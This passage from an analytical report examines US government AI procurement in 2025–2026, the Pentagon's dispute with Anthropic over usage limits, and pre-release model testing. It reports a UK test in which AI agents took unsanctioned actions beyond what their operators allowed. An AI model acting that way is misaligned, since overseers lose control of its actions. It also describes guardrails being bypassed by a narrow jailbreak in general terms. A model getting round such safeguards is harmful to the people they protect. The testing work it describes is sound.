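| Anthropic, March 2026 | $19 billion | An investor, unconfirmed | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $47 billion | The company | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.004% |
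| OpenAI, 2025 | $20 billion | The company | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | $70 billion | Unnamed sources, unconfirmed | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.003% |

The two investor figures come from a *Financial Times* report that Poulson cites, and the latest OpenAI figure comes from Axios. None of these revenues is audited, but the ratio would be tiny even if they were far off. In five months, the ceiling went from about 2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue to less than 0.5 per cent because commercial sales grew so fast. Commercial growth also shrank the Pentagon's share of the microchip market in the 1960s, over a much longer period.

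The table covers one contract per company and leaves out sales to civilian and intelligence agencies, as well as whatever Anthropic earned from the Pentagon's use of Claude through Palantir's software. The future market could also be much larger. Fortune (2026) puts federal technology spending at about $140 billion a year, of which AI is still a small part. A developer that won 1 per cent of that would earn $1.4 billion a year, or 3 per cent of Anthropic's run rate in May. That would be worth pursuing, but a company could still turn it down.

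### From one-dollar offers to a 40 per cent discount

Civilian agencies received even better terms than the Pentagon. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates prices for the whole federal government, began signing deals with AI developers in 2025 under its OneGov programme. In August GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for $1. Anthropic offered Claude for $1 per user, and Google later offered its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency.

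In 2026 the developers began to charge for use. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) sets out a 27-month agreement, starting on 1 October, that waives the usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and halves the price of usage. State, local and tribal governments get the same terms. OpenAI says more than a million government employees already have access to ChatGPT. Licences for a million people would cost $180 million a year at list price, nearly as much as the Pentagon's entire contract ceiling. OpenAI is giving up less than that, because many agencies would not have paid full price.

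Anthropic followed on 27 October, four days before its $1 offer was due to expire. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) announced a 40 per cent discount for all levels of government, with no minimum purchase. According to the company, about 500 government organisations were using Claude by then. It estimated that the discounts would save the government $1 billion, but did not say over what period. If that estimate is 40 per cent of list prices, Anthropic expects to sell governments $1.5 billion of services, more than seven times the Pentagon's ceiling.

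Cheap offers let a supplier build a customer base before it charges full price. Staff learn to use the product, managers rearrange work around it, and security officials approve it for sensitive information. An agency would have to repeat much of this to change supplier. Collecting training data is a less likely motive, at least for OpenAI, which says it does not train its models on what business customers put into ChatGPT Enterprise.

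Some paid sales are already following the $1 offer. The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026) cites a report that the Department of Health and Human Services intends to buy Claude models without inviting rival bids. Nobody has shown that the offer caused this, but a supplier would hope for such a sale after making one.

The discounts also carry a risk for agencies. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that the research firm Gartner has warned that usage-based costs are hard to predict, because suppliers do not clearly explain how they count and bill for usage. GSA says its AI deals have saved about $1.6 billion, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. But savings from a list price are a poor guide to what an agency will pay once it depends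 on the product and the discount ends.

### What the purchasing rules require

The Intercept's account of the 2025 agreements mentions no requirement for the companies to let outsiders test their models for dangerous capabilities or to protect model weights. Such a clause may exist, since the Pentagon blacked out large parts of the documents, including an entire section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment. The closest disclosed requirement is that the companies forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and called for independent assessment. The companies know their unreleased models best, so their forecasts are useful, but officials need a way to check them.

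Civilian buyers require outside checks on computer security. A cloud service generally needs approval under the FedRAMP programme before federal agencies can use it. Independent assessors examine controls such as who can log in and how the supplier detects intruders. Claude for Government holds approval at the programme's "High" level, which allows agencies to use it for sensitive but unclassified work. These controls help protect any copy of the model's weights inside the approved service, but they do not cover copies that the developer keeps in its own laboratories. The assessors also do not test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

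The White House budget office sets the general rules for buying AI. In March 2024, under President Biden, it encouraged agencies to ask suppliers of generative AI for the results of safety tests, including tests by outsiders. The Trump administration replaced this guidance in April 2025 with two memoranda. One requires agencies to test an AI system before they rely on it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The other directs them to avoid being locked in to one supplier and to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Neither applies to national security systems, so they do not cover much of the Pentagon's most sensitive AI.

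Later rules emphasise speed and the government's freedom to use what it buys. *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan and three executive orders of July 2025 that press agencies to buy and deploy AI quickly. One order requires language models sold to the government to be truthful and politically neutral. In August 2025 the Pentagon published guidance on securing the intellectual property rights it needs to maintain and upgrade AI systems, according to Business Law Today. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days to set purchasing criteria that would keep Pentagon models free of restrictions on lawful military use.

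These rules mostly protect the government as a customer, by safeguarding its data, its budget and its ability to change supplier. The government could require outside testing and protection of model weights as conditions of sale, much as it requires FedRAMP approval, and developers that want the business would have a reason to comply. But if complying cost too much, a developer could decide to forgo sales worth less than one per cent of its revenue.

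### Why developers accepted such small contracts

The companies cite public duty. OpenAI said it wanted "the people defending the United States to have the best tools", and Anthropic presented its 2025 award as part of a commitment to national security. Such statements are easy to make, but Anthropic's conduct gives them some support. It worked with intelligence agencies when the market was small, then gave up its Pentagon contract over the limits it wanted to keep. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, is more sceptical. She told The Intercept that Anthropic and OpenAI began to advertise their "red lines" on autonomous weapons long after they had signed contracts to build autonomous systems for the military.

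The agreements also let the companies comment on Pentagon strategy before it was final and learn what officials planned to buy. This access and influence probably mattered more to them than the first $2 million, especially while the same government was deciding how to regulate AI and which chips American firms could export.

Reputation matters most to newcomers. Reflection AI, a start-up that joined the classified-network agreements in May 2026, had not yet released a model and was reportedly seeking investment at a $25 billion valuation. Its spokeswoman said the agreement set a precedent for work across the government, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. xAI had a different reason to want official approval, because shortly before its 2025 award its founder, Elon Musk, had quarrelled with President Trump, and its chatbot,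 Grok, had produced racist and antisemitic comments (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

The hope of later sales explains the widest range of deals. Patriotism could explain work with the armed forces, but it is a weaker reason to discount ChatGPT or Claude for a state tax office. A company that expects governments to become large customers would do both, accepting a small payment and committing a few engineers' time now to be an established supplier when agencies begin to spend more.

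The government can withdraw side benefits such as influence, reputation and future sales. A developer that could easily forgo $2 million, or even $200 million, might still make concessions to keep a good relationship with the government. In early 2026, the Pentagon tested whether Anthropic would make such concessions.

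## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, and the Trump administration tried to cut it off from every federal agency and every defence contractor. By November the Pentagon had replaced Claude and an appeals court had upheld part of the punishment, but Anthropic had not given up the restrictions.

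### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Much of what the public knows about the negotiations comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The facts it sets out were largely undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon gained access to Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work. By January 2026 the terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human approval. While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, then awarded it the agreement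 worth up to $200 million.

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a new platform that gives Pentagon staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so exempting Anthropic would have breached a department-wide policy.

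### Each side's argument

In emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also believed that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The objection about weapons could stop applying as models improve, but the one about surveillance is harder to answer because its premise is that a use may be lawful only because Congress has not yet updated the law. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

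The Pentagon answered that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a private company should not add limits of its own. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argued that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits even though it said it did not intend to use Claude for the two prohibited purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

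Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, gave two examples of what worried him. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin's order records no attempt to stop it.

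Commanders could not sensibly wait for a supplier's permission during an attack, but this is a stronger objection to case-by-case approval than to limits fixed in advance, since a military that knows a product's limits can use something else for the excluded task. Michael has also described the limits more broadly than the record supports. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic did not allow weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an account sympathetic to the Pentagon, lists weapons development among the uses that Anthropic had permitted.

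### From the ultimatum to the designation

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies and the Pentagon's partners from working with it. He might instead, he said, use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions.

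These threats contradicted each other, since using the Defense Production Act would have implied that the Pentagon could not do without Claude, while the designation would have implied that Claude was too risky to use. The administration never invoked the Act against Anthropic, and no court decided whether the law could override a supplier's terms of use. An order to supply the existing model might have resembled the order that made a telephone company lend its lines to the FBI. An order to retrain Claude to refuse less would have required Anthropic to make something new, as the FBI had asked Apple to do.

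On 26 February Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the demand. President Trump replied on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Lawfare noted at the time that the government had apparently dropped the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

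OpenAI's agreement to work on classified networks is dated the same day, and other developers later made similar agreements. Amodei harshly criticized OpenAI in a memo to his staff that later leaked, calling the safeguards in its deal "safety theater".

Civilian agencies acted on the president's post within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same afternoon, and GSA removed Anthropic's models from USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Securities and Exchange Commission also cut off access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model.

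The Pentagon completed its formal designation of Anthropic on 3 March, but the talks continued. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the designation letter that day. On 5 March, the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### The two laws behind the designation

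Hegseth relied on two laws that use the same term, supply-chain risk, but define it differently. Congress passed the older one, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared attacks on military systems through the global technology industry. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in separate courts because only the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit hears cases under the 2018 act.

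| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data, or "otherwise" manipulating a product |
| Main power | Exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems | Exclude a supplier's products from the agency's systems and its contractors' work for it |
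| Court | Federal district court, California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, 2–1 |

Neither designation gave Hegseth the power to forbid all commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors. The government conceded in California that it had no statutory basis for that part of his order. A contractor's use of Claude for a commercial customer therefore differs from its use to fulfil a Pentagon contract, although Hegseth did not distinguish between them in his post.

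### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. She said that if the Pentagon worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Her final ruling on 27 August rejected the designation under section 3252 because Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms and had done nothing resembling covert sabotage. The law also required Hegseth to explain to Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, and he had not done so.

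The government's case for the designation rested on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not do this, and the government offered none to the contrary. A model does not change once the Pentagon has installed it, and Anthropic cannot access it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it for use.

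Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance" in the posts announcing the punishment. According to the memo, the risk had grown partly because Anthropic became hostile "through the press". Lin thought officials who really feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating with Anthropic, or later discussed working with it on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. She also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond before punishing it.

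Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, but not to ban Anthropic across the whole government and much of the private sector.

### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

The appeals court had refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it heard the case. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active war, and decided in the government's favour. From then on, Anthropic could sell to civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon, and defence contractors could use Claude only for work outside their Pentagon contracts.

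Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit's September decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The outcome depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word should be read alongside "sabotage" and "malicious", which imply bad intent. Katsas disagreed, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. He allowed that the company had "noble intentions", but held that its motives did not matter under this law and that it manipulated Claude whenever it trained the model to refuse a task.

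The majority also thought the Pentagon had good reason to worry. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the opinion mentions restrictions that had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and the uncertainty over the overseas operation. A defence system that depended on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. The judges found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a way to contest the decision. They rejected the First Amendment claim because they thought Anthropic lost the business for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

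Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. She argued that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

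The two courts applied different statutes, so their rulings on them can differ without contradicting each other. Their views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's contract position alone would not have led to the punishment, while the appeals court treated that position as the reason for it. Lin was also judging the president's order and Hegseth's wider boycott, which went well beyond a purchasing decision and contained most of the hostile language.

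Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon's systems, but Katsas wrote that it could do so "through model training". Anthropic cannot alter a model the Pentagon has already installed, but it decides how to train the next one. The Pentagon can test that model and reject it, though tests may miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. The refusals Lin described came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not from Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

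The majority's definition could reach well beyond Anthropic. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so each would be manipulating its product in Katsas's sense. The Pentagon would still have to find that the refusals created a significant risk to national security, but courts usually defer to such findings.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing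 Bid*), and the court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those three reversals are weak evidence without the number of rehearing requests the court refused.

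### What it took to replace Claude

The order of 5 March gave the Pentagon until about 1 September to remove Claude. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Work on Maven, the drone-video project that Google had left, had moved months earlier. After the appeals court's September ruling, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Replacing one supplier took more than six months, despite strong political pressure and rivals eager for the work.

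The Pentagon kept using Claude during the six-month transition away from it. According to Freedom Bunker, CNBC reported that Anthropic's models supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Officials who called the company an unacceptable risk thus relied on its product in combat, presumably because removing it immediately would have been worse. The transition gave them time to stop relying on it, and Amodei's offer to help made it less likely that Anthropic would obstruct them.

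It is hard to tell how much military capability the Pentagon lost by switching. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, but he had a strong incentive to praise the replacements. One official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That difference reflects GenAI.mil's limits as much as the models, since users of the platform could not build AI agents or connect it to their email.

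Michael admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model, regardless of how the dispute with Anthropic turned out. The Pentagon now uses several suppliers, which may prove the most lasting benefit of the dispute because the next refusal will disrupt its work less. But it could have diversified without punishing Anthropic.

The government still used some of Anthropic's products. After announcing its Mythos model in April, the company briefed senior officials and gave government partners access. News reports said that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use the model. When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the department used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for "war activities", supply-chain work or the things Anthropic refused to do. His answer was narrower than the spokesperson's statement and left open whether the department still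 used Mythos.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic feared that the full ban would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would have been twenty times what it could have earned from its Pentagon agreement in an average year. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the government's actions. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

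The company's run rate nevertheless more than doubled between March and May. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November. That was about 400 times the ceiling of the lost agreement. The shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day. They fell the next morning, when Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, but the decline began before he spoke.

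Civilian agencies also came back. Business Today reports Anthropic's claims that weekly users of Claude for Government increased about eightfold after February and that use by federal civilian agencies rose about twentyfold in a year. Nobody has verified these figures, and such multiples are easier to reach from a small base. Still, GSA, which had removed Claude from its own service in February, agreed to the discount deal in October.

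This growth does not prove that the full ban would have been harmless. Lin's injunction stopped the ban after four weeks, so she gave little weight to the company's later revenue. Anthropic still says its exclusion cost it billions in missed business. That could be true even though the company grew quickly, because demand elsewhere was strong.

### Whether the pressure worked

The Pentagon got most of what it wanted through ordinary negotiations, in which Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. The Pentagon's later ultimatum did not remove those two. Anthropic may have made smaller concessions in the draft contract of early March, since Michael thought a deal was close, but the two sides never signed it.

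The government's pressure on Anthropic failed because the penalty that survived in court was too small to outweigh what the company thought it would lose by giving way. That penalty, exclusion from Pentagon work, was upheld by the appeals court but threatened only a small part of Anthropic's revenue. The boycott by all defence contractors could have cost the company far more, but had no legal basis. A smaller firm, or one that sold mainly to the military, might have given in to the same threat.

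The effect on other developers is less certain. Anthropic's rivals may have signed agreements with the Pentagon for reasons other than fear. Hegseth said before Anthropic's punishment that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and the rivals had a commercial reason to sign because a competitor had just lost its place. No leading developer is known to have left defence work because of the dispute, although a firm could have decided not to bid without this becoming public.

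There is stronger evidence that the dispute caused alarm than that it led firms to withdraw from security work. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. In the appeals case, 15 outside briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government. Those supporting Anthropic included one from employees of OpenAI and Google and another from former service secretaries and retired officers. Such briefs come from people with strong opinions, so they do not measure how many firms will change their plans.

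If the appeals ruling stands, it will matter most to developers willing to do some military work but not all of it. Such a firm now risks being publicly labelled a security threat if the Pentagon later demands broader terms. The designation poses little risk to firms that accept every lawful use or have no defence business. A firm that wants limits could reduce its risk by accepting every lawful use from the start or by never becoming a supplier, but the Pentagon would gain only if the firm accepted.

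Anthropic's work on Mythos suggests that a dispute over defence supply need not end other security work. While it was suing the government, the company briefed officials before giving outsiders access to the model, and it helped to secure critical software at no cost to national security customers. The government did not need to threaten Anthropic to get this help, because the company had its own reasons to prevent the model's misuse and presumably wanted to repair relations with Washington.

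## Government testing of models before release, 2023–2026

Since 2023 developers have let American and British officials test many of their models before release, although neither government bought anything in exchange. Anthropic also briefed officials on Mythos while it was suing the Pentagon. Access to the models depended on the developers' consent, but in June 2026 the Trump administration issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The administration also persuaded OpenAI to delay the general release of one of its models.

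### Pledges, a reporting duty and the first agreements

AI developers' first promises on testing were loose. In June 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give his government early or priority access to their models for safety research. A month later seven American companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would let independent experts do some of the testing before release and would protect unreleased model weights. The experts did not have to work for a government, and a company that broke its promises faced no specific penalty.

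In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Britain launched the body now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It had funding and soon hired skilled researchers, but it had no legal power to require developers to provide their models. In April 2024, Politico reported that several leading developers had not yet let it test a model before release.

The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies training the largest models, defined as those using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their own safety tests, but they did not have to hand over the models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed it, and President Trump revoked the order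 on his first day in office in January 2025.

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Because the agreements were voluntary, they did not end with President Biden's executive order on AI. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and continued the testing.

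CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI, Anthropic and these three companies were all giving the government early access to their latest models before Trump signed his own testing order in June. Meta was the only holdout, and officials were urging it to join. The government had gained access to most of the leading models without buying it or passing a law, but it could not require Meta to take part.

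### What a developer hands over and what it gets back

A developer can give officials remote access to a model while keeping the weights on its own computers. The testers want a version close to the one customers will get, and often a second version with some safeguards switched off. If a model refuses to write attack software, the testers can't tell what it could do for someone who got around the refusal, so they study the model's capabilities and its safeguards separately.

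Testing also takes up the time of staff the developer would rather have working on products. When CAISI evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the company sent technical staff to Washington to answer the agency's questions, according to Quartz (2026). Testers see capabilities that competitors would like to know about, so confidentiality matters as much to the developer as to the government. Trump's June order calls for rules on nondisclosure, intellectual property, cybersecurity, insider risk, and what officials may use the model for.

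In return, the developer gets expert testers for free. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Some government testers also have knowledge that private consultancies cannot sell. A company cannot lawfully collect nuclear weapons secrets to check whether its model has worked them out, so Anthropic asked the US agency that maintains the weapons for help.

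OpenAI evidently values the service, since it has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Self-interest may partly explain this, because a friendly testing centre is easier for a developer to deal with than a regulator that can issue fines.

### A British test of AI agents

UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget. On 4 August 2026 it reported on AI agents it had assigned to look for software vulnerabilities. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

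Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 16 per cent of runs, if no run contained more than one. Mythos 5 accounted for almost nine-tenths of the incidents, but its failure rate also depends on how many of the 122 runs used that model. The experiment measured whether agents went beyond what their operators allowed, which tests of skill at finding flaws can miss.

The report came too late to change the launch of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to selected organisations in June, and there is no sign that Anthropic withdrew or altered the model because of it. The institute can't stop a release, so its findings have an effect only if the developer or someone with more power acts on them.

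### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a testing scheme. The scheme covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

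The process begins with a classified benchmark, a set of tests that officials use to decide how capable a model must be before it needs special handling. The director of the NSA sets that threshold after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House. A model above the threshold is called a "covered frontier model". Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn exactly how its model scored.

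Participation is voluntary for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing would be covered. If so, it can give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners". Under the order, this period ends when the first trusted partner receives the model, though Engadget and others describe it as 30 days before public release. If trusted partners then had the model for a month before its public release, officials could have seen it two months before the public.

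Trusted partners are organisations that receive the model early so that they can fix weaknesses in important systems before attackers have a similar tool. The developer and the government select them together. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such models. A trusted partner also gets a head start on its competitors and is a likely customer for the developer. Officials who help choose the partners therefore influence who benefits commercially.

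An earlier draft, which the White House abandoned, set the access period at 90 days. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would bring in an extra $300 million a month. If it were otherwise ready for sale, a 30-day wait would cost the developer $300 million in revenue and a 90-day wait $900 million. Even the shorter wait would cost more than the $200 million ceiling of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements. A company can avoid some of the loss by submitting the model during its own final tests, which is easier to arrange for 30 days than for 90. Cutting the period to 30 days therefore made the offer much easier to accept, but it gave officials less time to find problems and repair their own systems.

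| Arrangement | What the developer does | Officials get the model itself? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | Lets independent experts do some testing before release | Not necessarily | None |
| Biden order, 2023–2025 | Reports training plans, security measures and test results | No | Defense Production Act |
| US agreements, from 2024 | Gives access before and after release | Yes | By consent |
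| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | May give access up to 30 days before trusted partners | Yes, if the developer agrees | None |

The order's testing section ends with a clause that bars reading the section as authorising "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. The clause reassured developers that the NSA's threshold would not become a licence requirement. But it limits only that section, and officials kept whatever powers they had under other laws, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

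### Why Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5

In early June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra guardrails for public use. The system passed questions on certain cybersecurity and biology topics to a different model, Opus 4.8. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these guardrails. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that none of them found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. The company conceded that narrower tricks work on every model in the industry, including its own.

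On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that the letter required US permission before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched off both models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably check users' nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised other developers to consider whether they needed such checks.

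The letter gave no details of the security concern. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the government's reason. Officials said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's guardrails that gave it the capabilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It described the technique as asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release one.

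Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the evidence officials saw. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in playing down that evidence, but it made a claim about rival models that others could check. The government could reasonably have applied a stricter standard to Fable, since anyone who got past its guardrails would reach a much stronger model. Part of the difficulty is that a model must find a flaw before it can fix it, and the same answer can help a defender or an attacker.

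The Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5's users began to regain access the next day, after about 18 days without it. According to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to the company, Anthropic had promised in exchange to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Lutnick posted that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which is hard to reconcile with an order four weeks earlier that disclaimed any preclearance requirement.

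The suspension also shows a limit of testing before release. American officials had taken part in the tests, and the launch had gone ahead. A partner's finding later alarmed the government, whose own testers had either missed it or not thought it important enough to delay the launch.

Lawyers questioned whether export controls could lawfully restrict access to a model in this way, but Anthropic complied and negotiated. Its statement accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". (Members of Congress have since proposed making tests mandatory.)

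### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

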